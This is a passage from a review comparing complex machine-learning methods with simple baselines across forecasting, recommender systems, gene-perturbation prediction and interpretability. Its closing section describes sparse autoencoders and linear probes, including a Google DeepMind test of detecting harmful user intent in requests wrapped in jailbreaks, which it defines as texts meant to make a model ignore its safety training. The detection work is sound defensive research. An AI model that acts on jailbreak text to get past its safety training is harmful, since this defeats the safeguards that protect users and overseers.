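| Bayesian neural network, one series at a time | 7.92 | 16.82 | 12.09 | 47 |
| Median of smoothing and ARIMA | 7.91 | 15.07 | 10.97 | 78 |
| Median of 200 deep networks | 8.55 | 13.81 | 10.41 | 20,680 |

The deep networks were 5 percent more accurate than the statistical methods on average, but 8 percent less accurate when forecasting one month ahead. They also took about two weeks to compute, compared with just over an hour for the statistical methods, and tuning them took another 7,300 hours. About 75 networks would have been nearly as accurate as 200, with roughly a third of the computation.

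Makridakis and his co-authors thought the horizon mattered because of how they fitted the methods. Statistical programs usually minimise the error one step ahead, whereas the deep networks minimised it over all 18 months. To test this, they refitted Holt's method to minimise the error over all 18 months. It became worse at short horizons and better at long ones, so simple methods can gain some of the deep networks' long-range advantage.

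On all 3,003 series from M3, the median of the deep networks' forecasts had an error of 12.27 percent, compared with 13.04 percent for the median of the statistical forecasts. Three of the four kinds of network did worse than the statistical median when used alone. A linear regression trained on all the series had an error of 16.99 percent, worse than Naive 2, so learning across series helps only if the model is flexible enough to handle different seasonal patterns.

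### Do average results transfer?

All of these scores are averages over large collections, so Fildes advised companies to test methods on their own data. In his comparison, exponential smoothing beat the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, by about 27 percent on retail data and 15 percent on M4's daily data. ARIMA was the most accurate of three statistical methods on both data sets, although the size of the gain differed. Fildes also reported that, in other work with Shaohui Ma, a carefully applied machine learning method had beaten such methods by more than 10 percent, which a manager would not have expected from reading only about M4's six machine learning entries.

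Brundage (2019), in *The M4 Forecasting Competition*, likewise noted that M4 differed from the forecasting problems he had worked on at Google. M5 was closer to one real business, but Kolassa warned that Walmart is not a typical retailer. Walmart keeps prices low all year and runs few promotions, which makes its sales easier to forecast with exponential smoothing.

### Pretrained forecasting models

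The newest complex methods are large neural networks that a company trains once on a huge collection of time series. Users then apply them to their own series without further training. Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion data points.

Pretrained time series models have done well on shared benchmarks. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three of them beat every statistical and neural baseline listed on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) found that most of the pretrained models it tested beat the seasonal naive forecast and gradient-boosted trees on business process data.

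*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) compared pretrained models with simpler methods on 30 data sets. The best pretrained model, a small version of Chronos-Bolt, had an average error (MASE) of 0.88, compared with 1.41 for the naive forecast, 1.64 for ARIMA and 1.71 for exponential smoothing. An older pretrained model, Lag-Llama, did worse than the naive forecast. A few data sets with large errors dominate these averages, and the baselines did not include a combination of statistical methods, the hardest simple method to beat in M4.

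Another problem is that the benchmark data are public, so developers may have trained on them. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) distinguishes direct leakage, where the training data include the test series, from indirect leakage, where they include closely related series, such as readings from another sensor that recorded the same weather. *Foundation or Formula?* cites a count by Meyer and colleagues of 401 data sets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. Only about 6 percent of the data sets had never appeared in any model's training data.

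One solution is to test on data recorded after the models came out. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) did this and found that pretrained models were clearly better in some domains and clearly not in others. They gained most on Wikipedia page views, and the largest gain went to a model trained mostly on older page views. Such training is legitimate and useful for forecasting page views, but a company with a different kind of data can't expect the same gain.

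*Foundation or Formula?* also compared TimesFM-3 with the M4 entries on 1,000 monthly series, where it was level with the entries ranked fifth to seventh and behind the top four. M4's data had been public since 2018, so any leakage into its training data would have helped TimesFM-3. On 101 economic series that postdate its documented training data, TimesFM-3 was statistically level with the classical methods.

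### Which conditions favour which methods

The number of related series matters most. A complex method can estimate its many parameters reliably if thousands of series share patterns, as sales of Walmart's products do. With a single series, an average of a few simple methods is safer unless a model pretrained on similar data is available.

Short series hurt a method less if it can learn from other data. In *Foundation or Formula?*, automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing failed badly on simulated seasonal series with only two years of monthly data, because they fell back on non-seasonal models. TimesFM-3 did much better because it had already learned seasonal patterns. With four or more years of data, ARIMA was 21 to 24 percent more accurate than TimesFM-3 on series generated by a seasonal ARIMA model. This is the most favourable case for ARIMA, which was also given the length of the season,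 while TimesFM-3 had to infer it.

The deep networks had an advantage at long horizons on M3's series, but it may not extend to every pattern. On simulated series that grew and then levelled off, three pretrained models forecast a decline two to four years ahead, although the series stayed flat.

Complex methods also had a smaller advantage over simple ones on noisy series. The M5 winner ranked first of all teams at four of the 12 levels of aggregation, but only eleventh among the top 50 teams for sales of single products in single stores. On simulated products that sell only occasionally, TimesFM-3 had no advantage over simple benchmarks based on past sales.

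## What happened when simple baselines won in machine learning?

The organisers of the M-competitions held back the test data and scored every method in the same way, but researchers who propose a new machine learning method usually choose the data, baselines and settings themselves. Other researchers can check the result with a re-evaluation study, which reruns published methods against properly tuned baselines under the same conditions. Such studies have found that simple baselines matched or beat complex methods in recommender systems, long-range forecasting and predicting how cells respond to genetic changes. Researchers in these areas took up the findings at very different speeds.

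### Neural recommenders against nearest neighbours

A recommender system ranks items, such as films or products, for each user. Researchers usually test it on records of which items each user bought, rated or clicked on. They hide some of each user's items, run the system to produce a ranked list, and check how near the top the hidden items appear. The hit rate at 5, for example, is the share of hidden items that appear in the first five places.

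Before neural networks, the standard method for recommending items was matrix factorisation. It describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts the user's interest by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Neural Collaborative Filtering (NCF), published in 2017, replaced that sum with a neural network that can learn other ways of combining the lists. The paper reported higher accuracy than matrix factorisation, and later papers used NCF as a state-of-the-art baseline.

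In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach searched four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed neural methods for this task. They asked authors for missing code and data, waited 30 days for a reply, and could rerun seven of the 18. For each of the seven, they kept the original data and evaluation procedure and added simple baselines, trying 35 settings to tune each baseline.

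One of the baselines was item-based nearest neighbours, which follows the idea that people who bought this also bought that. It measures how similar two items are by counting the users they share:

similarity = users of both items ÷ (√(users of item 1) × √(users of item 2) + h)

Suppose 100 people bought a tent, 100 bought a sleeping bag, and 50 bought both. With h = 0, the similarity between the tent and the sleeping bag is 0.5. Two obscure books whose only buyer was the same person would have a similarity of 1, the highest possible. Setting h to 10 lowers the similarity only to 0.45 for the tent and sleeping bag but to 0.09 for the books, because the books have only one buyer. To score a new item for a user, the method adds up its similarities to the k most similar items the user already has. The researchers tried k from 5 to 800 and h from 0 to 1000.

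Simple baselines often beat the neural method in six of the seven cases. The table shows the hit rate at 5 on the two data sets for neural collaborative filtering (NCF). SLIM is a linear model that predicts a user's interest in an item from a weighted sum of their interactions with other items. The researchers ran it only on the film data.

| Method | Pinterest (images) | MovieLens (films) |
|---|---|---|
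| Most popular items for everyone | 0.166 | 0.304 |
| Item-based nearest neighbours | 0.710 | 0.483 |
| SLIM | – | 0.559 |
| NCF | 0.702 | 0.549 |

On Pinterest, the nearest-neighbour method beat NCF by only 1 percent, nearly a tie. On MovieLens, NCF clearly beat nearest neighbours but lost narrowly to SLIM. NCF required far more computing than the older methods but did not beat the best of them on either dataset.

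Some of the original papers also contained mistakes. The NCF code used scores on the test data to choose the number of training rounds. SpectralCF beat the best simple baseline by 50 percent on the film data that its authors shared. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noticed that the shared test set contained far more popular items than a random split would produce. When they split the data at random, as the SpectralCF paper had described, the method did slightly worse than recommending the most popular items to everyone.

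The exception was Mult-VAE, a neural method that beat every heuristic by 10 to 20 percent. It beat SLIM by at most 5 percent, and on Netflix data it had no lead over SLIM on the measure both methods were tuned for.

The researchers tuned the baselines themselves but ran nearly all the neural methods with the settings that the original papers recommended. They considered this fair because they used the same data and procedure as those papers, whose authors had every reason to look for good settings. A new search for settings might still have improved some of the neural methods. An extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), covered 26 papers and reran the methods from 12 of them. Simple or linear methods outperformed 11 of the 12, and the other was clearly better on only one data set.

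### The case for the complex recommenders

In 2020 Rendle and colleagues compared NCF closely with matrix factorisation and found that, with proper tuning, the plain sum of products was the better way to combine embeddings. But re-evaluations did not always favour simple methods. *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) describes a 2023 comparison by Anelli and colleagues that tested graph neural networks against simple methods. Graph neural networks treat users and items as points in a network and pass information along the links. The simple methods did surprisingly well on some data sets, but on others at least some of the graph networks beat them. The best graph network was often UltraGCN, which is much simpler than the rest.

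Companies have reported using complex recommenders successfully for years. Academic data sets may put these methods at a disadvantage, since models with many parameters need a lot of data, as the later M-competitions showed. The Netflix Prize contest released 100 million ratings in 2006, but by 2019 researchers commonly used a few hundred thousand, partly because neural methods took so long to tune. The small size of academic data sets is a reasonable defence of neural recommenders in industry, but not of papers that claimed a win on those data sets.

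### Reruns in 2025 and 2026

Six years after the first study, two members of the same group co-wrote *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025). Intent-aware recommenders try to infer why a person is browsing, for instance to buy a gift or to pass the time. The researchers identified 13 recent papers from leading outlets and got the code for five of them to run (38 percent, compared with 39 percent in 2019). Each of the five models performed worse than at least one traditional method.

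Two of the five, DCCF from 2023 and BIGCF from 2024, used the same versions of three data sets. On data from the social network Gowalla, the share of a user's hidden items that reached the top 20 was 0.189 for DCCF and 0.206 for BIGCF, but 0.235 for item-based nearest neighbours. The BIGCF paper compared its method with fifteen baselines, mostly recent neural ones, and reported exactly the same numbers as the DCCF paper for most of the baselines they shared. The DCCF paper had limited every baseline to embeddings of 32 numbers, although the best size differs from method to method. A third paper had fixed the size at 64 "for a fair comparison", which handicaps any baseline that needs more.

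That third paper introduced KGIN, which took about 33 hours to train on a data set of fashion purchases. A nearest-neighbour method took under three minutes and was more accurate. Shehzad and colleagues also found that the music data supplied with KGIN repeated training examples in the test set for 17,290 of 23,566 users. After they removed the duplicates and split the data again, simple methods still did better.

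Recommender researchers next borrowed diffusion models from other fields. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data step by step, and image generators use it to turn random noise into a picture. The researchers treated a user's history as a noisy record of the user's tastes and trained a model to clean it up. In *Diffusion Models for Recommendation*, Benigni and colleagues reran four such models from the 2023 and 2024 SIGIR conferences, and at least one existing baseline matched or beat each of them. They could reproduce one of 12 published scores for CF-Diff and one of 18 for GiffCF.

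Their strict test required the published score to lie within one standard deviation of the average of ten reruns, and the reruns to vary by no more than 2 percent. An honestly reported single run would fail the first condition about a third of the time, which is far too rarely to explain only one success in 18. The GiffCF paper had also chosen its settings based on their test scores.

The researchers gave the 19 baselines 50 tuning trials each and left the diffusion models at their published settings. They acknowledged the imbalance and said they wanted to check whether the original papers had tested against strong enough baselines. The 2026 version of the study better addresses the objection about unequal tuning. Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2026) report that tuned simpler baselines consistently beat even the original papers' scores for the diffusion models.

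Benigni and colleagues also doubted that diffusion models suit recommendation. A diffusion model generates varied samples, but the usual test rewards one fixed list of the most likely items. The recommender versions add only a little noise to each user's history, so they work more like an ordinary noise filter than a generator.

### How much recommender research changed

Some researchers on diffusion models accepted the criticism. In *Eval4DiRec*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite the study, which by then covered nine algorithms. They built shared software that runs 14 diffusion recommenders under the same conditions. They say they do not assume diffusion models are better than other methods, though they still describe the models' potential as strong.

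RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems, responded by opening a track for reproducibility papers in 2020, a year after the first study. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, report that the track grew from two papers that year to 22 in 2025. They concluded that it had improved transparency and documentation but had done little to widen the range of data and evaluation methods. More than half of its papers in 2025 did not focus mainly on reproducing earlier work, and the organisers narrowed its scope again in 2026. Even in this track, 29 of 50 papers did not report how they had divided the data into training and test sets.

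Authors now share code much more often. A study of recommenders built on graph neural networks found that 90 percent of papers shared code for the proposed model. But Shehzad and colleagues found that none of the papers they examined on intent-aware recommenders shared code for the baselines or the tuning. *We share our code online* (Shehzad, Breuer and colleagues, 2025) argues that sharing only the new model's code is usually not enough, because a paper's central claim is that the model beats others.

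Benigni and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers barely use nearest-neighbour methods as baselines for session-based recommendation, which predicts the next click in a visit, despite their good results. Two papers from autumn 2026 suggest that practice is still uneven. *REGER* (2026) proposes a method that generates item codes the way a language model generates words, and its main baselines are neural models such as SASRec and TIGER. *Beyond the Beam* (2026) includes item-based nearest neighbours and a linear model, but it puts them in an appendix and fixes the nearest-neighbour settings at 100 neighbours with h = 0. With those settings, two items that share a single customer can again look identical. Both papers fit the pattern that the re-evaluations describe, though two papers are too few to show how common it is.

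### One-layer linear models against Transformers

Long-range forecasting means predicting hundreds of steps ahead, such as hourly electricity use for the next month. Around 2021, researchers began to adapt the Transformer, the neural network design behind large language models, to this task. Its central mechanism, attention, computes how much weight to give each earlier element of a sequence. Researchers reported large gains over older methods with successive versions such as Autoformer and FEDformer.

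Zeng and colleagues suspected that the gains came from something else. The older neural baselines forecast one step, treated that forecast as data and repeated the process, so their errors accumulated. The Transformers forecast the whole horizon at once. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022), Zeng and colleagues tested this with the simplest model that also forecasts everything at once. If x₁ to x_L are the last L values, the forecast h steps ahead is

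forecast(h) = w(h,1) × x₁ + w(h,2) × x₂ + … + w(h,L) × x_L

Each future time step has its own set of weights, which the model learns from the training data. When the data contain many variables, such as the readings of hundreds of electricity meters, all the variables share the same weights.

Two variants prepare the data first. NLinear subtracts the latest value from the whole series, applies the weighted sum, and adds the latest value back. For the series 100, 110, 104, the subtraction gives −4, 6 and 0. With weights of 0.5 on the first value and 0.25 on the second, the forecast is 104 − 2 + 1.5 = 103.5. If all the weights are zero, NLinear is the naive forecast. DLinear computes a moving average of the series, treats the remainder as seasonal movement, and applies a separate weighted sum to each part. A moving average is a weighted sum of past values, so DLinear's forecast is too, and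 the plain model could in principle learn the same forecast. The variants differ in how easily they learn good weights.

The linear models beat the Transformers across nine data sets, including electricity use, road traffic, weather and exchange rates. Shuffling the order of the past values usually made the linear models much less accurate but hardly affected some of the Transformers, which suggests that those Transformers were making little use of the order of events.

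A one-layer linear model that uses 336 past values to forecast 720 steps has 336 × 720 = 241,920 weights. It is simple in the sense that Green and Armstrong proposed, because its users can understand how it reaches a forecast, but it does not have few parameters.

### Better Transformers and better linear models

One reply, *Effectively Modeling Time Series with Simple Discrete State Spaces* (2023), agreed that the Transformers' success might come from forecasting the whole horizon at once, which a single linear layer can do. But it objected that the number of weights in such a layer grows with the product of the history and forecast lengths. It proposed a neural network that keeps a running summary of the past, and reported higher accuracy with smaller models, especially at long horizons.

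Other researchers improved the Transformer. Nie and colleagues introduced PatchTST, which groups neighbouring values into patches, much as a language model processes words instead of letters, and handles each variable separately. They reported errors about a fifth lower than the best earlier Transformers, and a smaller but fairly consistent improvement over DLinear. Another version, iTransformer, applies attention across variables instead of across time. Both papers compared their models with DLinear, a linear model that new Transformers now had to beat.

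Other researchers were using the linear baselines within a year. *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (2023), a benchmark that appeared ten months after Zeng and colleagues' paper, included both DLinear and NLinear and tuned how much past data they used. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) calls the two "widely used baselines". *EMForecaster* (2025), a paper on forecasting in wireless networks, still describes DLinear as having beaten many leading Transformers.

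Linear forecasting also became its own research area. RLinear rescales each series before the linear layer and reverses the scaling afterwards. FITS splits the series into waves of different frequencies and applies the linear step to those. *OLinear* (2025) describes Transformers and linear models as the two families that attract the most interest, and reports that Transformer forecasters consistently perform better when its linear module replaces attention. Some linear methods are now complex compared with the one Zeng and colleagues proposed, so a winning "linear" model may not be simple.

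By 2025 some researchers doubted that the benchmark could identify a best model. Brigato and colleagues argued in a position paper that no single model is best at long-range forecasting. They trained more than 3,500 networks on 14 data sets and found that slight changes in the experimental set-up or the error measure could overturn the claim that newly published models were advancing the field. This finding weakens the claims for PatchTST and its successors, as well as any general claim for linear models. The original criticism still stands, that the early Transformers had not shown any benefit from their complexity.

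### Predicting how cells respond to genetic changes

Biologists can switch individual genes in a cell on or off, a change called a perturbation, and then measure the expression of thousands of other genes (how much RNA the cell makes from each). There are too many genes, and especially pairs of genes, to test them all, so a model that predicted the effects of untested perturbations would save a lot of laboratory work and could suggest drug targets.

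GEARS, a neural network that uses a map of known relations between genes, is one of the best-known attempts to predict how perturbing genes changes gene expression. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* tested it on two screens with 1,543 and 1,092 perturbations and reported lower errors than a baseline that assumes nothing changes, a method that passes the effect of a perturbation along an estimated network of genes, and an earlier neural network called CPA. If many perturbations disturb cells in similar ways, a model can easily beat the no-change baseline by learning the shared disturbance, without learning anything about particular genes.

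Later methods used foundation models, large neural networks first trained on general data from tens of millions of cells and then adapted to particular tasks. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with deliberately simple baselines, and none of the seven outperformed the baselines. To test predictions for pairs of genes, they trained the models on 100 single perturbations and half of 124 paired perturbations, then tested them on the remaining pairs, repeating this with five random splits.

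Their baseline for pairs adds the effects of the two single changes. *Systema*, another 2025 evaluation, used two baselines that only take averages. Suppose a gene's expression level, on a logarithmic scale, is 5 in untreated cells, 6 after a change to gene A and 5.5 after a change to gene B, and averages 5.2 over all perturbed cells in the data. The table shows what each baseline predicts when a researcher changes A and B together.

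| Baseline | Rule | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Repeat the level in untreated cells | 5 |
| Perturbed mean | Average over all perturbed cells | 5.2 |
| Matching mean | Average of the levels after A and after B | 5.75 |
| Additive | Add both effects to the untreated level | 6.5 |

The additive baseline cannot predict an untested single gene, because it has no measured effect to add. For that case Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used a linear model, which *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* later adopted as a baseline and wrote as

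expression = G × W × Pᵀ + b

G holds a short list of numbers describing each gene whose expression the model predicts, P holds a similar list for each perturbation, and b is each gene's usual expression level. The program fits only W, which has 100 entries if each list has ten numbers, regardless of how many genes there are. The foundation models have millions of parameters.

Other groups reported similar results at about the same time. *Systema* tested CPA, GEARS and the foundation model scGPT on ten data sets from six sources and found that its two averages did about as well. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025), Wong, Hill and Moccia of Pfizer presented a simple baseline that outperformed both the leading deep learning methods and other simple neural networks. Since these groups used different baselines and data, a mistake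 in one study is unlikely to explain the result.

### The dispute over metrics

The main reply was that a method can do well on the usual scores without predicting how genes differ. The perturbed mean predicts the same response for every untested gene, which can give a low average error if perturbations have a lot in common. But identical predictions can't help a company choose which of 200 genes to target. A deep model with the same average error could be more useful if it got some of the differences between genes right.

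*Systema* addresses this problem by separating effects specific to a perturbation from systematic variation, the differences between perturbed and untreated cells that most perturbations share. The resulting scores are more informative, but they did not vindicate the deep models. *Systema* concluded that predicting the effects of untested perturbations is considerably harder than the standard scores suggest. A change of metric can therefore show that a simple baseline is useless for a task without showing that the complex method is good at it.

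Newer studies have looked for measures on which foundation models do better, and some have found them. A review of the field, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, cites six benchmarks that favour simple linear baselines and three more recent ones that give a more nuanced picture, and says that "the jury is still out". It recommends choosing the metric according to the intended use, which is sensible provided that researchers do so before they see which method scores best.

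Developers have meanwhile kept proposing larger models. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* compared a new model with CPA, GEARS and several combinations of gene descriptions with gradient-boosted trees, a stronger set of methods than GEARS had been compared with. But the simplest baseline it describes is still the assumption that nothing changes. On a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known stimulus, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported that a method without a neural network matched or beat four deep models on four data sets. It describes the advantage of foundation models over simple predictors as contested.

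### Comparing the three responses

Citations are easy to find in all three areas, but they are the weakest sign that a field has absorbed a result. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether a language model can write baselines for scientific papers, cites all three cases as evidence that peer review has trouble catching inadequate baselines. The other signs differ a great deal across the areas.

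| Area | First broad re-evaluation | Simple baseline in new papers | Wider change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | 2019 | Still uneven in 2026 | Reproducibility track from 2020, more shared code |
| Long-range forecasting | 2022 | Common within about a year | Linear models became a research area |
| Cell responses | 2025 | Several papers use them, others still rely on no change | New evaluation methods, dispute over metrics |

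Long-range forecasting researchers took their baseline result into account fastest, and probably most completely. One likely reason is that they already shared a small set of standard benchmarks, so adding DLinear to a table took little work and a referee would notice if it was missing. Recommender researchers had no such shared set. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues counted more than 20 public data sets in the papers they examined, and most of the data sets appeared in only one or two papers. An author who wants to include nearest neighbours therefore has to run and tune it again for each new set-up, and its absence isn't obvious if the author leaves it out.

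The linear models also gave ambitious researchers something to build on. PatchTST could attract attention by beating DLinear, and RLinear could do so by improving it. A new paper gains little from refining nearest neighbours, which dates from the 1990s.

It is too early to judge the research on cells, because the main re-evaluation appeared only in August 2025. Its title says that deep learning does "not yet" outperform linear baselines, which leaves room for a better model to win, as Smyl's hybrid did in M4. Some new comparisons already include the simple baselines, which took much longer to happen in recommender research. But researchers have not agreed on which errors matter, so the developers of a new model can still claim success on one measure when it loses on another.

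## How did interpretability researchers respond to simple baselines?

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a neural network, not only its output. Many of them work on AI safety, because a model's internal calculations might show something that its answers don't. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called understanding these calculations a task of "overriding importance".

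From late 2023, many interpretability researchers worked on sparse autoencoders, a complex tool. In early 2025, three studies compared them with much simpler methods, which mostly performed better. Two of the studies had co-authors who had built the autoencoders being tested.

### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer of the network, it represents each token by a list of numbers called an activation, often several thousand numbers long. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts some property of the text from this list, such as whether the user is asking for help with a crime. It computes

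score = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂ + … + b

where the x's are the numbers in the activation. Researchers usually find the weights by logistic regression on labelled examples. Probes are cheap to train and to run.

Steering means changing the activations while the model writes. One simple method, difference in means, needs some texts that contain a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and some that don't:

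new activation = activation + α × (average with the concept − average without it)

A larger α pushes the model harder towards the concept, but it also makes the model worse at following instructions.

Probes and difference in means need labelled examples, so researchers have to know in advance what they are looking for. They could avoid this if each neuron stood for one concept, but neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so pack several into each.

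A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe its two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and sets every feature below a threshold to zero. The decoder tries to rebuild the original activation as a weighted sum of the remaining features. Training minimises

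squared error of the rebuilt activation + λ × number of active features

The second term is the sparsity penalty. With λ = 2, activating a feature lowers the total loss if it cuts the squared error by 3, but not if it cuts it by 1. The autoencoder therefore describes each token with a few features out of many thousands. Another language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it, such as "mentions of living rooms". A researcher can use the feature as a detector, or steer the model by raising the feature's value.

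The most ambitious hope was that autoencoders would give a complete and accurate list of the concepts in a model, so that researchers could check the model for deception or other dangers. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. That year the team released Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024).

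Researchers mostly judged autoencoders by how well they rebuilt activations with few features. But Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing a model's activations at one layer with the rebuilt ones made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. Leo Gao and Neel Nanda, who both worked on autoencoders, largely agreed with him in the comments. Autoencoders could still be useful if they rebuilt activations imperfectly, so researchers also needed to compare them with other methods on practical tasks.

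### An advantage created by a weak baseline

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had run on the front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. For the autoencoder probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, and the researchers chose among ten settings for each.

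They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random "yes" example higher than a random "no" one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

Kantamneni and colleagues avoided choosing winners on the test data by training several classifiers and keeping the one with the best validation score, as a practitioner would. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the autoencoder probes added. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding these probes slightly lowered the average test score because their validation lead on those tasks was partly luck.

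The researchers had expected autoencoders to help most when good data were scarce. They tried training sets with as few as two examples, sets with 95 percent of examples in one class, and sets with up to half the labels flipped. Autoencoder probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these cases.

They also did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single autoencoder feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The feature had a sensible label but responded mainly to the English words.

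These results conflicted with an earlier report by Anthropic researchers, who had found autoencoder probes slightly ahead on one data set. The Anthropic researchers had used the whole text and not just the last token, taking the highest value that each feature reached anywhere in it. This is called max-pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared three set-ups:

| Autoencoder probe | Baseline | Autoencoder wins |
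|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled over all tokens | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Better of the two, chosen on validation data | Better of last token and attention pooling, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

In the second comparison, the autoencoder probe uses features instead of raw activations, but it also uses information from the whole text, which the baseline does not. A reader who saw only the first two rows would credit the autoencoder with an advantage that came partly from the extra tokens.

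The Anthropic researchers had pooled their baseline too, but they had taken the maximum of each number in the raw activation. This works poorly because a single position in that list usually has no meaning of its own. Attention pooling instead learns two sets of weights. One decides how much each token matters, and the other measures the evidence in it:

score = sum over tokens of (importance of the token × evidence in the token)

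Suppose a text has three tokens with raw importance scores of 0, 2 and 0. A standard formula (the softmax) turns these into shares of 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. If the tokens' evidence values are −1, 3 and −1, the total weighted by these shares is about 2.1, so the probe's output is "yes". A baseline that used only the last token would score −1, so its output would be "no".

The three percentages seem to come from a small number of tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that they ran the pooled comparison on 60 data sets, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If those are the counts, the stronger baseline removed five of the nine wins, which is enough to undermine the apparent advantage but too few to estimate its true size.

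One autoencoder feature led Kantamneni and colleagues to suspect that many sentences in a standard grammar data set had wrong labels. Three language models, voting on a sample of 1,000 sentences, disagreed with a quarter of the labels. The researchers then found that logistic regression could expose the same errors, though the single autoencoder feature classified the mislabelled sentences more accurately.

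In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that promising results had "initially tricked" them several times, and that each advantage had faded when they looked hard for a better baseline. They openly reversed a more positive post they had published a few months earlier, and said they had wanted autoencoders to beat the baselines.

One commenter objected that the study took activations from the same layer for every task. If a model doesn't represent a concept clearly at that layer, even a perfect autoencoder would fail, while an ordinary probe could combine many weakly related signals. The objection is fair if the study is treated as a test of whether autoencoders find the model's real concepts, but it matters less to someone who just wants a working classifier.

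### Prompting beats steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested both detection and steering. They took 500 concepts per test from the labels of Gemma Scope features and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. For steering, each method had to make a Gemma model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

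overall score = 3 ÷ (1 ÷ concept + 1 ÷ instruction + 1 ÷ fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question scores 0.

The table shows averages over two layers in each of two models. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers placed that instruction before the user's question. LoRA fine-tuning retrains the model by adjusting a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

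| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Since the ratings are whole numbers, any answer that avoids a 0 on all three questions scores at least 1. The autoencoder averaged 0.165, so at most one in six of its answers did this. Prompting beat the autoencoder on 94.5 percent of concepts, counting ties as half a win.

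The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but steered even worse than the autoencoder, so a direction that identifies a concept does not necessarily produce it. A classifier based on word counts detected concepts nearly as well as the best methods, which suggests that the machine-written texts contained easy verbal clues and that the detection results may be a poor guide to harder cases.

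Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the feature labels were partly to blame. An automatic program had written the labels, which tended to describe individual words instead of broader ideas. A feature with a wrong label scores poorly even if it does what it learned to do. Using labelled data to choose features raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which confirms that many labels were poor, but did not improve steering.

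### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a post about their own test. They chose a task that matters for safety, detecting users with harmful intentions. Many of the harmful requests in the data came with jailbreaks, texts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers trained on about 4,000 examples and tested on about 3,900 others from different data sets, with different jailbreaks.

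An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the probe fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but was clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. The researchers then retrained the autoencoders on chat data, in case the originals had missed features that matter in conversations, but this closed only about half the gap.

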